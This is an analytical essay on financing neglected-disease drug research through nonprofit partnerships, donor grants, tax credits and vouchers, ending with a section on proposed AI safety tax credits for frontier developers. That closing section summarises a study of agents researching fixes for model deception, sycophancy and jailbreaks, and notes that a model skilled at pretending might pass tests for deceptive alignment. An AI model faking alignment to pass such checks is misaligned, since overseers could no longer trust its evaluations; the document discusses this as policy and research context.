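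PDPs also have disadvantages, most of which cause delay. Interviewees gave seven reasons why nonprofits take longer than companies, including shortages of money, slow decisions and long negotiations over access to companies' compounds, and none argued that nonprofits were faster. A company that already owns the compound can skip those negotiations, and one with large profits doesn't have to wait for a donor's next round of grants.

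The figures don't show a delay, though. The nonprofits took 9.7 years to develop simple molecules, compared with 10.9 in the model, and 10.9 years to develop complex ones, compared with 11.1. These data are even sparser than the cost data, and some averages rest on a single drug. Moran's *A Breakthrough in R&D for Neglected Diseases* (2005), which Vieira and colleagues cite, found that PDPs developed drugs at about the same pace as industry, while public bodies working alone took longer.

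If delays occur, the usual cost figures won't reflect most of their harm. When a drug candidate waits a year while its developer looks for money, the cash cost barely rises. But if the drug would save 1,000 lives a year, 1,000 more people die because of the delay.

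## Who pays for the partnerships and how steady the money is

How often a PDP has to delay trials for lack of money depends on its donors. The main source on these donors is G-FINDER, an annual survey of spending on neglected disease research that began in 2007. Impact Global Health, formerly Policy Cures Research, runs the survey.

### What G-FINDER measures

The survey collects figures from governments, international bodies, foundations, companies, universities and PDPs. It covers everything from basic science to studies of a product after its approval, but excludes the cost of delivering medicines, routine disease surveillance and research on health systems. For some diseases, it counts only products aimed at poorer countries. Without that rule, HIV drugs developed for rich countries would dominate the figures.

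Impact Global Health converts every figure into US dollars and adjusts it for inflation using the International Monetary Fund's estimates of consumer prices, according to Our World in Data (2026). Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), which covers 2023, shows total spending rising by almost 4 percent before the inflation adjustment and falling slightly after it. Even the adjusted figures may overstate how much research the donors fund, because clinical trial costs can rise faster than consumer prices.

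Organizations also join and leave the survey, so where this affects a year-to-year change, the survey gives a second figure based only on organizations that answered in both years. In 2023, small companies reported 22 percent more spending than the year before, but much of the increase came from companies new to the survey. Among those that answered in both years, spending fell by nearly half.

G-FINDER reports companies' figures only as combined totals, to protect confidentiality, so nobody can use them to check whether a particular company did more research after receiving a subsidy. It also measures spending rather than results. The 2023 edition added full coverage of products in development, and a separate tracker lists approvals, but dividing one year's approvals by the same year's spending would mean little, because donors and companies pay for most of a drug's development years before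 it is approved.

The Gates Foundation, the largest donor to PDPs, also pays for Impact Global Health's survey. This doesn't seem to have stopped Impact Global Health from criticizing the foundation, since it openly questions the foundation's biggest current project.

### Who gives and how much

In 2023, the world spent $4.17 billion on neglected disease research, nearly $650 million less than at the 2018 peak. Governments provided 63 percent of it, their lowest share on record, according to Impact Global Health. Foundations provided $929 million and companies $619 million.

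PDPs received about $300 million of this, or 7 percent. (The dollar figure is estimated from the survey's report that their funding fell by $16 million, or 5 percent.) This was the fifth yearly fall in a row, and it took their funding to a record low, less than half the 2014 level and over 60 percent below the 2008 level.

The Gates Foundation provided almost half of the $300 million. MMV received 22 percent of the total and IAVI 20 percent, so the other PDPs shared about $175 million.

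| Donor to PDPs | Before 2023 | 2023 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | Over $100 million higher in 2018 | About $145 million | Cut by nearly a quarter in 2024 |
| UK | Cut by almost two-thirds between 2020 and 2021 | $40 million | Raised by 55 percent in 2024 |
| German research ministry | $22 million in 2018 | $4 million | €50 million over six years for five PDPs |
| Australian foreign ministry | Previous funding round | Nothing, between rounds | Slightly larger round from 2024 |

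All the figures for 2024 and after except the Australian one come from Anderson (2026), *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*. The Gates Foundation's cut of nearly a quarter was about $35 million, and the UK's $22 million increase offset more than half of it.

Edwards (2017), in *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns*, described the risk of the whole field relying on a few donors. That risk came true for PDPs when the Gates Foundation cut its grants to them. Its grants in 2023 were almost three-quarters below their 2008 peak, which implies a peak of about $550 million a year in today's money. These cuts alone account for most of the fall in PDPs' funding since 2008.

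The fall in 2023 is less alarming than it looks. The US National Institutes of Health cut its grants to PDPs by $17 million, mainly those to FHI 360, a nonprofit that took part in a network of HIV prevention trials. Without that cut, PDPs' total funding would hardly have changed. Australia's missing payment also lowered the total, although Australia had not stopped supporting PDPs. The 15-year decline is more worrying, because a single year's figure can mislead in either direction.

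### Where donors sent their money instead

In 2023, foundations gave small drug and biotechnology companies a record $152 million, up 40 percent from the year before and nearly as much as the $158 million they gave PDPs. The funders who know PDPs best may have decided that companies are a better investment.

The other explanation is that funding depends on which products are in late trials. These trials are expensive, so funding for a disease jumps when a promising product reaches Phase 3 and drops when the trial ends. Spending on drugs for river blindness, for example, peaked in 2016 during trials of moxidectin and fell steeply after its approval. If the most promising product at the time belongs to a company, that company will get a large grant, whatever the donor thinks of PDPs.

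The largest recent example is M72, a tuberculosis vaccine. The Gates Foundation is developing it through its own nonprofit, the Gates Medical Research Institute, with additional money from the Wellcome Trust. Spending on tuberculosis vaccines rose by $59 million in 2023 to a record $154 million, mostly because of M72. Impact Global Health puts the cost of testing the vaccine at $500 million, more than all the PDPs together received in 2023. It also estimates a roughly 30 percent chance that M72 will be less effective than the existing vaccine, and says that research on other diseases has lost funding to M72.

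Failed trials also reduced funding. Annual spending on HIV microbicides has fallen by more than $200 million from its 2008 peak. Annual spending on HIV vaccines fell by nearly $250 million between 2018 and 2023, after several late-stage failures. PDPs such as IAVI specialized in these products, so some of the decline in PDPs' funding probably reflects funders' judgement of HIV prevention research.

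That can't be the whole explanation, because the Gates Foundation spent $775 million on neglected disease research in 2023, its highest total since 2009. Its grants to PDPs still remained over $100 million below their 2018 level. It gave IAVI $24 million more than in 2022 and MMV $6 million more, but it gave most of the other PDPs less.

A third possible explanation is that the Gates Foundation now employs its own drug developers at the Gates Medical Research Institute, so it has less need of a PDP to choose projects and supervise the work. One argument for PDPs was that few donors have enough of these staff to manage a portfolio themselves, and most governments still can't. If the foundation left PDPs for this reason, its departure is no reason for the UK or Switzerland to leave as well.

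The shift is evidence that a capable donor can sometimes do without a PDP, but it doesn't show that donors prefer tax credits. A foundation that gives a small company a grant still chooses the project, whereas a tax credit leaves that choice to the company. The shift is therefore little evidence of whether companies would choose neglected diseases if a government let them decide.

### The cuts since 2025

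In 2025, the US government withdrew almost all of its support for nonprofits that develop medicines for the poor, according to Mark Sullivan's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (Devpolicy Blog, 2026). He lists DNDi, MMV, the TB Alliance and the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP) among those affected.

The direct loss to PDPs may have been smaller than this suggests. No single US agency gave them as much as the UK's foreign ministry in 2023, although several agencies contributed. But the UK is also reducing its aid budget, to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027, and Germany plans further cuts to global health funding.

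DNDi's research spending fell by 23 percent in 2025, according to Anderson. It is hard to say how much of this was due to lost donations, because some trials of acoziborole were ending around then, and a PDP's spending falls when a large trial finishes. DNDi also caps each donor's share of its funding, which should have protected it better than most PDPs from the loss of a single government's support.

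The US Congress was less eager to cut funding than the administration. The Global Health Technologies Coalition's *2025 Impact Report* describes House and Senate bills for 2026 that largely rejected proposed cuts at the State Department, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies. The coalition lobbies for this research and credits its own work for the result. Even if the money comes back, a PDP may have lost its trial staff by then, and it can't simply resume its work.

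In May 2026, the UK announced awards to ten organizations for 2025 to 2028, according to FCDO's *New funding for Global Health Product Development Partnerships*. The UK had held the competition for these awards in 2024, before the American cuts, so they are better seen as regular UK funding than as a replacement for the lost US money.

PDPs have also started to share costs. DNDi, MMV and GARDP announced an alliance in June 2026, and DNDi and MMV now have a joint team for registering drugs. Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks* reports that multi-year grants have secured the three organizations' finances for the next five years. GARDP's deputy director, Peter Beyer, said they weren't afraid of going under. That is reassuring, but a PDP can shrink without closing, as DNDi did in 2025.

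The outlook after those five years is less clear. At a conference in Berlin, Veronika von Messling, a senior official in Germany's research ministry, called PDPs "an amazingly good deal" but warned that donors could no longer promise to keep every good PDP in business.

Closing some weak PDPs would help, since they use money that better ones could spend. But PDPs compete for donors rather than for customers as companies do, so the one that closes may just be the one whose disease appeals less to donors. With so few PDPs working on each disease, there may also be no better-run rival to take over its work. The diseases with the least money are already in this position. Funding for research on trachoma, an infection that causes blindness, averaged $2.6 million a year in the decade before 2021 and fell to zero in 2023.

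### A $30 billion endowment

Sullivan proposes a Global Health Forever Fund to free nonprofits from the cycle of grants and cuts. About 15 governments, development banks, sovereign wealth funds and wealthy individuals would each contribute $2 billion, totaling $30 billion. The fund would invest the money and spend only the returns. Returns of 4 percent above inflation would provide $1.2 billion a year, and the fund would distribute most of it through PDPs. Contributors could withdraw their money after ten years.

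The yearly payment would be four times what PDPs received in 2023, although some of it would go to getting medicines to patients. But contributors would be giving up more than it might seem. A government that lends $2 billion without interest loses whatever that money would have earned, which at 4 percent is $80 million a year. The plan therefore amounts to 15 donors each giving $80 million a year for a decade. In 2023 the UK gave PDPs half that, and Anderson reports that no other government gave more. (A government that can borrow at less than 4 percent would pay less than $80 million, but only because the fund takes risks with the borrowed money.)

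The plan's main advantage is that donors would commit for ten years at once. A drug that takes 11 years to develop needs at least two renewals if its donors give four-year grants. If each renewal has an 80 percent chance, the chance of getting both is 64 percent. A single ten-year commitment would cover ten of the 11 years.

The repayment clause makes "forever" doubtful, though. If inflation is 2 percent and the fund keeps up with it, the fund would hold $36.6 billion after ten years. Repaying the original $30 billion would leave $6.6 billion, enough for about $260 million a year. If contributors also wanted full compensation for inflation, nothing would be left. Sullivan suggests paying it from any profits from the fund's own projects, but expects most projects to earn nothing.

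The fund's investments can also lose value. If they lost a fifth in the first year, the fund would have $24 billion and could safely spend $960 million, but it would still owe its contributors $30 billion. It would then have to choose between cutting its grants further and risking being unable to repay everyone.

Sullivan cites the Wellcome Trust as a working endowment. Wellcome has lasted, but its spending on neglected disease research fell three years in a row, to 26 percent below its 2020 peak. An endowment makes a foundation's income more predictable but doesn't oblige it to spend that income on the same diseases every year. Sullivan's fund would be a steadier source of funding only if its rules reserved the money for neglected diseases.

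Another of his examples is the Global Health Investment Fund, which helped pay for moxidectin. The Gates Foundation's *Global Health Investment Fund* page lists news that the fund and moxidectin's developer sold a priority review voucher. Because the fund could earn money from successful products, it is weak evidence on whether 15 contributors would tie up $2 billion each for products that mostly earn nothing.

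A smaller fund might still be worth trying. At the same rate of return, $7.5 billion would yield $300 million a year, as much as PDPs received in 2023. But most of the donors who could afford it are now cutting their aid budgets. A government that won't promise $40 million a year may not want to contribute $2 billion.

### Grants compared with tax law

Tax credits tend to be more stable than grants because a credit usually continues until legislators vote to change it, while a grant ends unless somebody renews it. The UK's vaccine relief lasted 14 years though hardly anyone used it, and the US credit for rare disease drugs kept its original rate for more than three decades.

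Tax credits may also be easier to defend. Beyer told Swissinfo that members of parliament increasingly ask how global health money will benefit their own population. The benefit is obvious when a credit supports research at home, but a grant to a nonprofit in Geneva takes more explaining. Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions* suggests that the preference for spending at home is strong even when the money comes from a research budget.

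Even when a tax credit is stable, a company can stop its research at any time. In 2023, multinational companies cut their spending on HIV drugs for poorer countries by 32 percent, partly because work on one daily pill had ended, and their spending on HIV vaccines by 58 percent after two failed trials. A tax credit would have stayed in the law, but the government would have paid out less each time a company stopped.

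Even so, companies' spending has been steadier than donors' grants to PDPs. Companies' spending fell by 24 percent, from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024, according to Swissinfo. PDPs' funding fell by over 40 percent between 2020 and 2023. This is a weakness of PDPs, because a donor can't count on the other donors to keep one running.

Multinational companies' total spending is steadier, but it is concentrated on a few diseases and does little for patients with diseases the companies don't work on. In 2023, 65 percent of it went to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Their spending on the neglected tropical diseases has grown by more than $60 million since 2020, but over 80 percent of that growth went to dengue drugs, for which there is some market.

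Governments could make grants steadier, more like tax law, by committing money for ten years instead of four and staggering the renewals so that a PDP never faces several at once. They could also raise the payments in line with inflation. At 4 percent inflation, the fifth yearly payment of a fixed grant buys about 15 percent less than the first, even if the donor pays everything it promised.

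## How far the partnerships depend on pharmaceutical firms

A ten-year grant would make a PDP's budget more stable, but the PDP would still depend on drug companies, which own most of the compounds it could test and most of the factories that could make its drugs. A sceptic could therefore see a PDP as an indirect way of paying those companies.

DNDi's spending suggests that it does more than pass money to drug companies. According to its *2025 Financial Report* (2026), DNDi spent €52.9 million in 2025, including €25.8 million on its own employees. Another €15.0 million paid for outside research, trials, manufacturing work and supplies. Even if drug companies had received all of that €15.0 million, it would have been 28 cents of each euro DNDi spent, and its partners for this work also include universities and public institutes.

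What DNDi gets from companies is harder to measure, because much of it never passes through a bank account.

### What companies contribute

DNDi received in-kind contributions worth €16.0 million in 2025, slightly more than the value of the research it bought. More than half of the total was scientists' time, and most of the rest was research services. The contributors included the drug companies Novartis, Eisai and Shionogi, universities in Dundee and São Paulo, research institutes in India and Ethiopia, and a law firm. The accounts don't show how much each contributor gave, so the drug companies' share could be most of the total or a modest part of it.

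Visceral leishmaniasis accounted for 88 percent of the contributions to DNDi, and the rest came to about €2 million. Novartis may have provided much of the leishmaniasis work, since its compound LXE408 is in trials for the disease. If so, a decision at one company could remove a large part of the help DNDi gets.

The €16.0 million is also incomplete. DNDi records only what its partners agree to declare and can show to an auditor. It doesn't count discounts, so a company that charges half the market price for a test has contributed nothing by this measure. The value of a good compound isn't included either. Hoechst's early work on fexinidazole was worth a great deal to DNDi decades later, but it doesn't appear as a gift in any year's figures.

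Companies contribute much less in cash. In 2025 Sanofi paid DNDi €450,000 for work on registering acoziborole and under a supply agreement for the drug, and Novartis paid DNDi €400,000. Together these payments equal 1.6 percent of DNDi's spending. DNDi could easily replace this money but would struggle to replace the companies' compounds or manufacturing.

### What companies get in return

The large drug companies that Moran and colleagues interviewed in the early 2000s mostly talked about their reputations and getting established in growing markets. PDP staff give more practical reasons. One told Vieira and colleagues that diagnostics companies valued the PDP's collection of patient samples, which are very hard to get for some diseases. Others mentioned knowledge of local health systems and experience of working with communities during trials, which companies often lack and don't want to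 pay for.

A company can also learn something it can use elsewhere. If it gives a PDP an approved drug to study in a group of patients in whom the drug hasn't been tested, the results may help it get approval to sell the drug to that group. A PDP often pays for early research that a company would not have risked its own money on. In exchange, one interviewee said, the PDP asks for a lower price in poor and middle-income countries.

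This is mostly the PDPs' view of why companies work with them. It is plausible, but a company might give a different list.

### Who sets the price

Access terms, which keep a product affordable, are easiest to get before the work starts. The best example is MenAfriVac, a meningitis vaccine developed by PATH and the WHO. African governments wanted it to cost less than $0.50 a dose, and Vieira and colleagues describe how this ceiling shaped the whole project. The partners obtained nonexclusive patent licenses and the know-how to make the vaccine, and it went on sale at the target price. By 2019, 340 million people had received it, according to TB Alliance's *New Report Reveals that R&D Partnerships Serving Neglected Communities have Produced Dozens* (2021).

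Few PDPs can offer a manufacturer hundreds of millions of customers, though. A company may accept a tiny profit on each dose when it expects to sell to that many people. For a drug that a few hundred people need each year, no price would be both affordable and profitable, which is why free supply is so common. Sanofi, for example, has promised to keep donating fexinidazole to the WHO.

Even complete control over pretomanid, its tuberculosis drug, would not let the TB Alliance set the price of the treatment. Patients with highly drug-resistant tuberculosis take pretomanid for six months with two other drugs, linezolid and bedaquiline, and bedaquiline came from Johnson & Johnson. For example, if the other two drugs together cost twice as much as pretomanid, halving the price of pretomanid would make the treatment only a sixth cheaper.

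MMV developed tafenoquine jointly with GSK, a large pharmaceutical company. The drug is given as a single dose to prevent relapses of vivax malaria, which can occur without another mosquito bite because the parasite can lie dormant in the liver. The PDPs list tafenoquine among their successes, and GSK can do the same. When both partners are essential, the credit can't sensibly be divided, so it is a mistake to count the drug as evidence for PDPs and against companies.

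### How vouchers bring in money

The US created priority review vouchers for tropical diseases in 2007, and the law sets no end date. A company with a likely bestseller will pay for a voucher because reaching the US market a few months earlier can add a lot of sales. A drug for patients who can't pay can therefore earn money from a company that has nothing to do with the disease.

When the US approved fexinidazole, Endpoints News' *Sanofi's sleeping sickness drug wins FDA OK and a lucrative priority review* estimated that the drug's priority review voucher might sell for about $100 million. Sanofi (2021) announced that the voucher had gone to DNDi and that the two would share any benefits. DNDi's *2022 Financial Report* says instead that Sanofi received the voucher and DNDi had a contractual right to a share. The accounts list Sanofi as the source of DNDi's share. DNDi valued that share at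 €39 million, received €10 million of it in 2022, and got the last €28.3 million in February 2025.

If the voucher was worth $100 million, DNDi's share was between 40 and 45 percent, depending on the exchange rate. That share equaled about 70 percent of the €55.4 million DNDi had spent on fexinidazole. The original money came from donors, including seven European governments, according to a Sanofi filing republished by CapEdge. DNDi kept the proceeds for future work and put €34 million into a new reserve.

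That reserve helped when donors cut back. In 2025 DNDi spent €4.4 million more than it took in, and the reserve covered €3.5 million of the gap. About half of that went to fundraising, advocacy and general management, and a quarter to work on dengue and snakebite. An organization that is losing donors has good reason to look for new ones, and the voucher money came with fewer restrictions than most grants, though someone who gave money to cure sleeping sickness might not have expected this spending.

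DNDi's other voucher income was much smaller. In 2017 the US approved benznidazole, an old drug for Chagas disease, for children aged 2 to 12. The drug company Elea received the voucher, and Pink Sheet's *Proceeds From Chagas Treatment Priority Review Voucher Will Help Ensure Access* reported that the partners had agreed to sell it. DNDi got $7.5 million through the Mundo Sano foundation. If that voucher was also worth about $100 million, DNDi's share was under a tenth. The difference may be fair, since DNDi says its fexinidazole share reflected what it had put into that drug. But a PDP can't assume a voucher will pay for much of its research.

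A company that earns a voucher without a partner keeps all the money. Valneva, which makes a chikungunya vaccine, sold its voucher for $103 million. Fierce Biotech reports that it planned to spend the money on research, including a late-stage trial of a vaccine against Lyme disease, which is common in rich countries. So a voucher can pay for work on neglected diseases or for something else, depending on who receives it.

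Medicines Development for Global Health (MDGH), the nonprofit that developed moxidectin, had only the Global Health Investment Fund to share its voucher with, and no drug company.

### Do companies keep control?

Critics of PDPs worry that companies give up very little. Lezaun and Montgomery (2015), in *The Pharmaceutical Commons*, observe that partnerships for tropical diseases depend on companies sharing what they own, particularly their intellectual property, and they see a paradox in the role of private property. A company can share a compound only if it owns it, and the owner decides who may use the compound and for which diseases. On this view, companies do share, but they can limit what they share whenever they like.

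PDPs don't always try to change this. One person told Vieira and colleagues that researchers and vaccine developers keep the intellectual property, and presented this as a strength because it lets the PDP act as a neutral broker. Companies would probably bring fewer compounds to a PDP that insisted on owning them.

Secrecy strengthens the critics' case. DNDi publishes its own share of the fexinidazole voucher, but the public can't tell whether the split was fair without knowing how much Sanofi kept and how much it had spent. The public also can't check whether a company's low-price promise has exceptions that would matter to a middle-income country. Donors could fix part of this by requiring PDPs to publish the terms on price, territory and supply, even if the chemistry stays confidential.

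The usual reply to critics is that a PDP without companies would have few compounds and no factories. This is mostly right, and critics also underestimate how much a PDP learns. Several people interviewed by Vieira and colleagues described comparing candidates from different organizations side by side. A company usually sees only its own results, so a PDP may know more about the field as a whole than any of its partners.

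MDGH is the best evidence that a nonprofit can do more by itself. It was the only sponsor of moxidectin's US application. Mark Sullivan writes on the Devpolicy Blog that MDGH was the first nonprofit to distribute its own medicine in a country where the disease occurs, and that over 120,000 people in Ghana and Angola received moxidectin in the past year. However, MDGH had help from TDR, and moxidectin is only one drug.

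In *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, Sullivan wants to go further and add nonprofit factories, which he thinks would be the most cost-effective way to supply new products. MDGH supported the paper financially. His idea could work for drugs that millions of people take, but it makes little sense for sleeping sickness. Fewer than 1,800 tablets of acoziborole would treat every reported 2024 case of the disease's main form. Even if many more people needed the drug, building a factory for it would be wasteful when Sanofi can make a batch between other products.

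### When the two kinds of funding work together

If PDPs need companies this much, governments may not have to choose between funding PDPs and subsidizing companies. Sullivan describes nonprofit development as a complement to the market. In economics, two things are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable. A subsidy might persuade a company to keep its tropical disease chemists, and a PDP could then take their best compound through trials that the company would never have run. The fexinidazole voucher also worked this way, since it rewarded Sanofi financially for a drug it was giving away.

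PDP funding and tax credits for firms can also overlap. If a company claims a tax credit for a trial that a PDP has already paid for, the public pays twice for the same trial. A government that funds both would have to exclude those costs from the credit.

Partnerships face a harder problem when the company loses interest. Sullivan reports that Japan's drug industry association has called the current arrangements unsustainable and that other companies have quietly withdrawn. He thinks companies resent being asked to help develop a medicine and then expected to donate it.

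Suppose a company leaves a PDP just before Phase 3 and takes the compound with it. The public money spent so far is then mostly wasted. On the Portfolio-to-Impact model's figures for a simple new drug, bringing another compound to the same point would cost about $57 million, including failures, and each candidate would need nearly eight years. If the PDP has the right to keep the compound, it can go straight to Phase 3 with a new partner without losing that investment.

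PDPs and subsidies to companies are complements only if the nonprofit keeps the right to continue the project when the company leaves. Otherwise, every grant to the PDP adds value to a project the company can still end, and the company can use the threat of ending it to demand a higher price or more money.

Even with a clause in its contract, the PDP needs the trial data, permission to use the patents, instructions for making the drug, and a manufacturer who can follow them. Vieira and colleagues cite research which found that being able to switch partners made the meningitis vaccine project less risky. The PDP also needs money. A Phase 3 trial in the model costs about $10 million a year, or nearly €9 million, while DNDi spent €5.1 million on all its outside clinical work in 2025.

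Some companies will refuse to sign such a clause, especially if they hope to sell the same compound in rich countries. A reasonable compromise is to limit the right to the neglected disease and the countries where it occurs. The company gives up little, because it had no profitable market there. A government could ask for the same right in return for a tax credit, so that a drug it had helped pay for would not be abandoned.

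## The case for AI safety tax credits to frontier developers

Tax credits did little for neglected diseases, partly because few drug companies were working on them. By contrast, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, already employ people to study how their models could cause harm. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A tax credit for safety research could help them expand research they already do.

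### Three proposals

In March 2025 a US advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), began asking Republicans in Congress for a 25 percent tax credit, according to Axios. To qualify under ARI's memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a developer would have to spend more on safety research than it did the year before, publish the findings except for anything too sensitive, and have a public policy on how it handles risks as its models improve. Eight kinds of research would qualify, from alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values) to data privacy and "human-AI collaboration". The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

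The second proposal is from *Racing to Safety* (*SMU Law Review*, 2026), by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, two law professors at the University of Alabama. They argue that developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making AI powerful than on making it safe, because developers keep the profits while the public bears the worst risks. They propose a tax credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a rule under which the government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

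Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, explains in a review of a 2025 draft that the research credit is modeled on the US orphan drug credit. In that draft, the credit would have covered alignment research, tests of whether attackers can manipulate a model, work on explaining how models reach decisions, and staff training.

Taking tax benefits back would do little by itself. If a developer has claimed $10 million in credits and its model then causes $1 billion of damage, it loses only the $10 million, or 1 percent of the damage. A careless developer that never claimed the credit loses nothing. The 2025 draft also included escalating tax penalties for developers that broke safety standards, according to the abstract on TaxProf Blog. The published article's abstract doesn't list those penalties among its three mechanisms.

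*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, includes the research credit in a larger package of rewards. Businesses would get a tax credit of perhaps 10 percent on what they pay for safety-certified AI services. Developers with good safety records would get priority for government contracts, and about three organizations a year would win a presidential medal.

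The customer credit is a pull incentive, since a developer gains only if it has a certified product to sell. It could also be expensive. If certified services had annual sales of $50 billion, a 10 percent credit would cost the government $5 billion a year.

### What developers can offer

The best argument for subsidizing developers is that they have advantages nobody else has. They can study a model before its release, have huge amounts of computing power, and employ many of the people who understand these systems best. If they find a way to make a model less deceptive, they can use it in their next product without persuading another company to adopt it.

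But a developer also has other uses for its computing power. OpenAI announced in 2023 that a new safety team would get 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Arbel reports that the team received only 1 to 2 percent, and OpenAI disbanded it within a year. Arbel compares this to the period before the orphan drug credit, when drug companies had plenty of money but spent it on other diseases. A credit could be enough to lead a research director to give the next set of chips to a safety team instead of another team.

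A study from Anthropic gives some idea of what developers can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do safety research on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with something harmful).

For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small, publicly available model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests, and the agent tried again. The agents weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's answers or train on the test questions. The researchers threw out any method that made the model significantly worse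 at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents found improvements on all ten problems. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. The leading methods also improved results on a test the agents hadn't seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent.

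That comparison is much less impressive than it sounds. The agents could test and revise their ideas, while the humans had one attempt and never saw a score. The agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck, while the humans' 20 percent is an average. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal on deception at only 20 percent. It also says the results are more a sign that AI can find promising methods for people to refine than a direct comparison.

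The study's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is fairer because the agents need a test to measure their progress, and the most worrying failures may not have one yet.

Most of this work didn't require a frontier developer. A university could do the same work, because the models were public, each training run needed one chip, and Anthropic has released its code.

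One experiment did need a developer, because no outsider could have run it without Anthropic's permission. Chen and colleagues gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The 65 percent probably overstates the improvement, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the score. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

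The study also shows that some safety research is cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it trained models on, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, and a 25 percent credit would save Anthropic about $240. If more safety research becomes this cheap, taxes will rarely be what limits it. Anthropic also did the study without a safety credit, so a credit for it would have had no additionality.

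### What the 25 percent applies to

ARI's memo leaves open whether a developer gets 25 percent of all its safety spending or only of the increase over last year. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's longer explanation of the proposal, answers this with an example. A fictional developer called Matrix has $40 million of qualifying spending and gets 25 percent of the whole amount, or $10 million. A developer therefore has to spend more than it did last year to qualify, but it then gets the credit on all its qualifying spending.

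(Haykel then calls the $10 million "tax-exempt" income, which would save Matrix only $2.1 million at the US corporate tax rate of 21 percent. The figures below assume a true credit.)

Suppose a developer spent $100 million on safety research last year. The two designs give very different results.

| Spending this year | Credit on all spending, if above last year's | Credit only on the increase |
|---|---|---|
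| $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| $101 million | $25.25 million | $0.25 million |
| $150 million | $37.5 million | $12.5 million |

Under ARI's design, the first dollar above $100 million earns a $25 million tax credit. A developer planning a slight cut to its safety budget would therefore have a strong reason not to make it. But a developer with a flat budget could add a token amount every year and have the government pay a quarter of the total.

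Paying only for the increase avoids that but weakens the incentive. An extra dollar of research earns the developer 25 cents this year, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that later loss is equivalent to losing 22.7 cents today, so the net gain is about 2.3 cents. Keeping the extra dollar in the budget permanently doesn't help, because the developer earns 25 cents once for research it has to pay for every year. A credit advertised as 25 percent would therefore hardly change developers' plans.

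In the credit's last year, however, an extra dollar earns the full 25 cents because there is no later credit to lose. This would give developers a reason to put off research until that year.

Under either design, a developer gets the credit even if it would have increased its spending anyway. If it was already going to raise its spending from $100 million to $150 million, it gets $12.5 million under the narrower design and $37.5 million under ARI's, and the public gets no extra research in return. This is likely to happen often, because AI companies have been growing fast and their safety budgets probably grow with them.

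A better baseline might be safety's share of the developer's total research budget. A company that doubled its spending on both safety and other research would get no credit, while one that moved staff from other work to safety would. The baseline could also be fixed at the share from before the law passed, so doing more this year wouldn't reduce next year's credit.

### What counts as safety research

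A company can more easily beat any of these baselines if it can change what it calls safety research. It would do much of the work in ARI's eight areas anyway to sell its product. Customers want a chatbot that protects their data, resists hackers and does what they ask, so a developer could describe the engineers who work on these things as safety researchers. If it reclassifies $50 million of such work and adds it to its $100 million safety budget, it collects the $37.5 million in the table without doing any new research.

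Arbel takes this objection seriously but thinks developers wouldn't divert a safety subsidy to making AI more powerful. They already have every reason to invest in that work, he argues, so it would be irrational to build elaborate schemes to redirect a modest subsidy to it, especially at a risk to their reputations. But a developer could cheat more easily by claiming the credit for work it was already doing, as drug companies did with the orphan drug credit. It would only need to define safety broadly enough to include that work.

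Honest developers would also have trouble separating safety work from other work. Arbel notes that many safety tests track a model's general ability, so a smarter model can look safer even if nobody worked on safety. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully is alignment research, but it also makes a better product. A government could limit the credit to research with little commercial value, such as tests of whether a model would deceive its developer. That would reduce relabeling but also exclude some useful work.

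Someone would have to check companies' claims for the credit, and ARI would let the IRS consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Federal Trade Commission. According to Narotzki, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel acknowledged in their draft that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI and that no measures of safety are widely accepted. They would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refine the categories later. This is a reasonable start if the credit is small, but with a large credit, companies would have time to build their budgets around the broad categories and then lobby to keep them.

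ARI's publication rule would let outside researchers see what the public was paying for. But a paper doesn't show how much the research cost or whether the developer would have done it anyway. The developer could also use the exception for sensitive findings to hide weak work, so a reviewer with security clearance would need to see the full version.

Certifying products for Arbel's customer credit would be harder still. He suggests requiring "resistance to deceptive alignment", meaning that a model doesn't merely pretend to share its developer's goals, but a model that is good at pretending might pass a test for this.

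### Companies without taxable profit

If Matrix made a loss and owed no tax, a non-refundable credit of $10 million would save it nothing that year. The company could perhaps keep the credit for later, as US companies generally can with unused research credits, but if it waited five years to use it, the credit would be worth only about $6.2 million today at a 10 percent discount rate.

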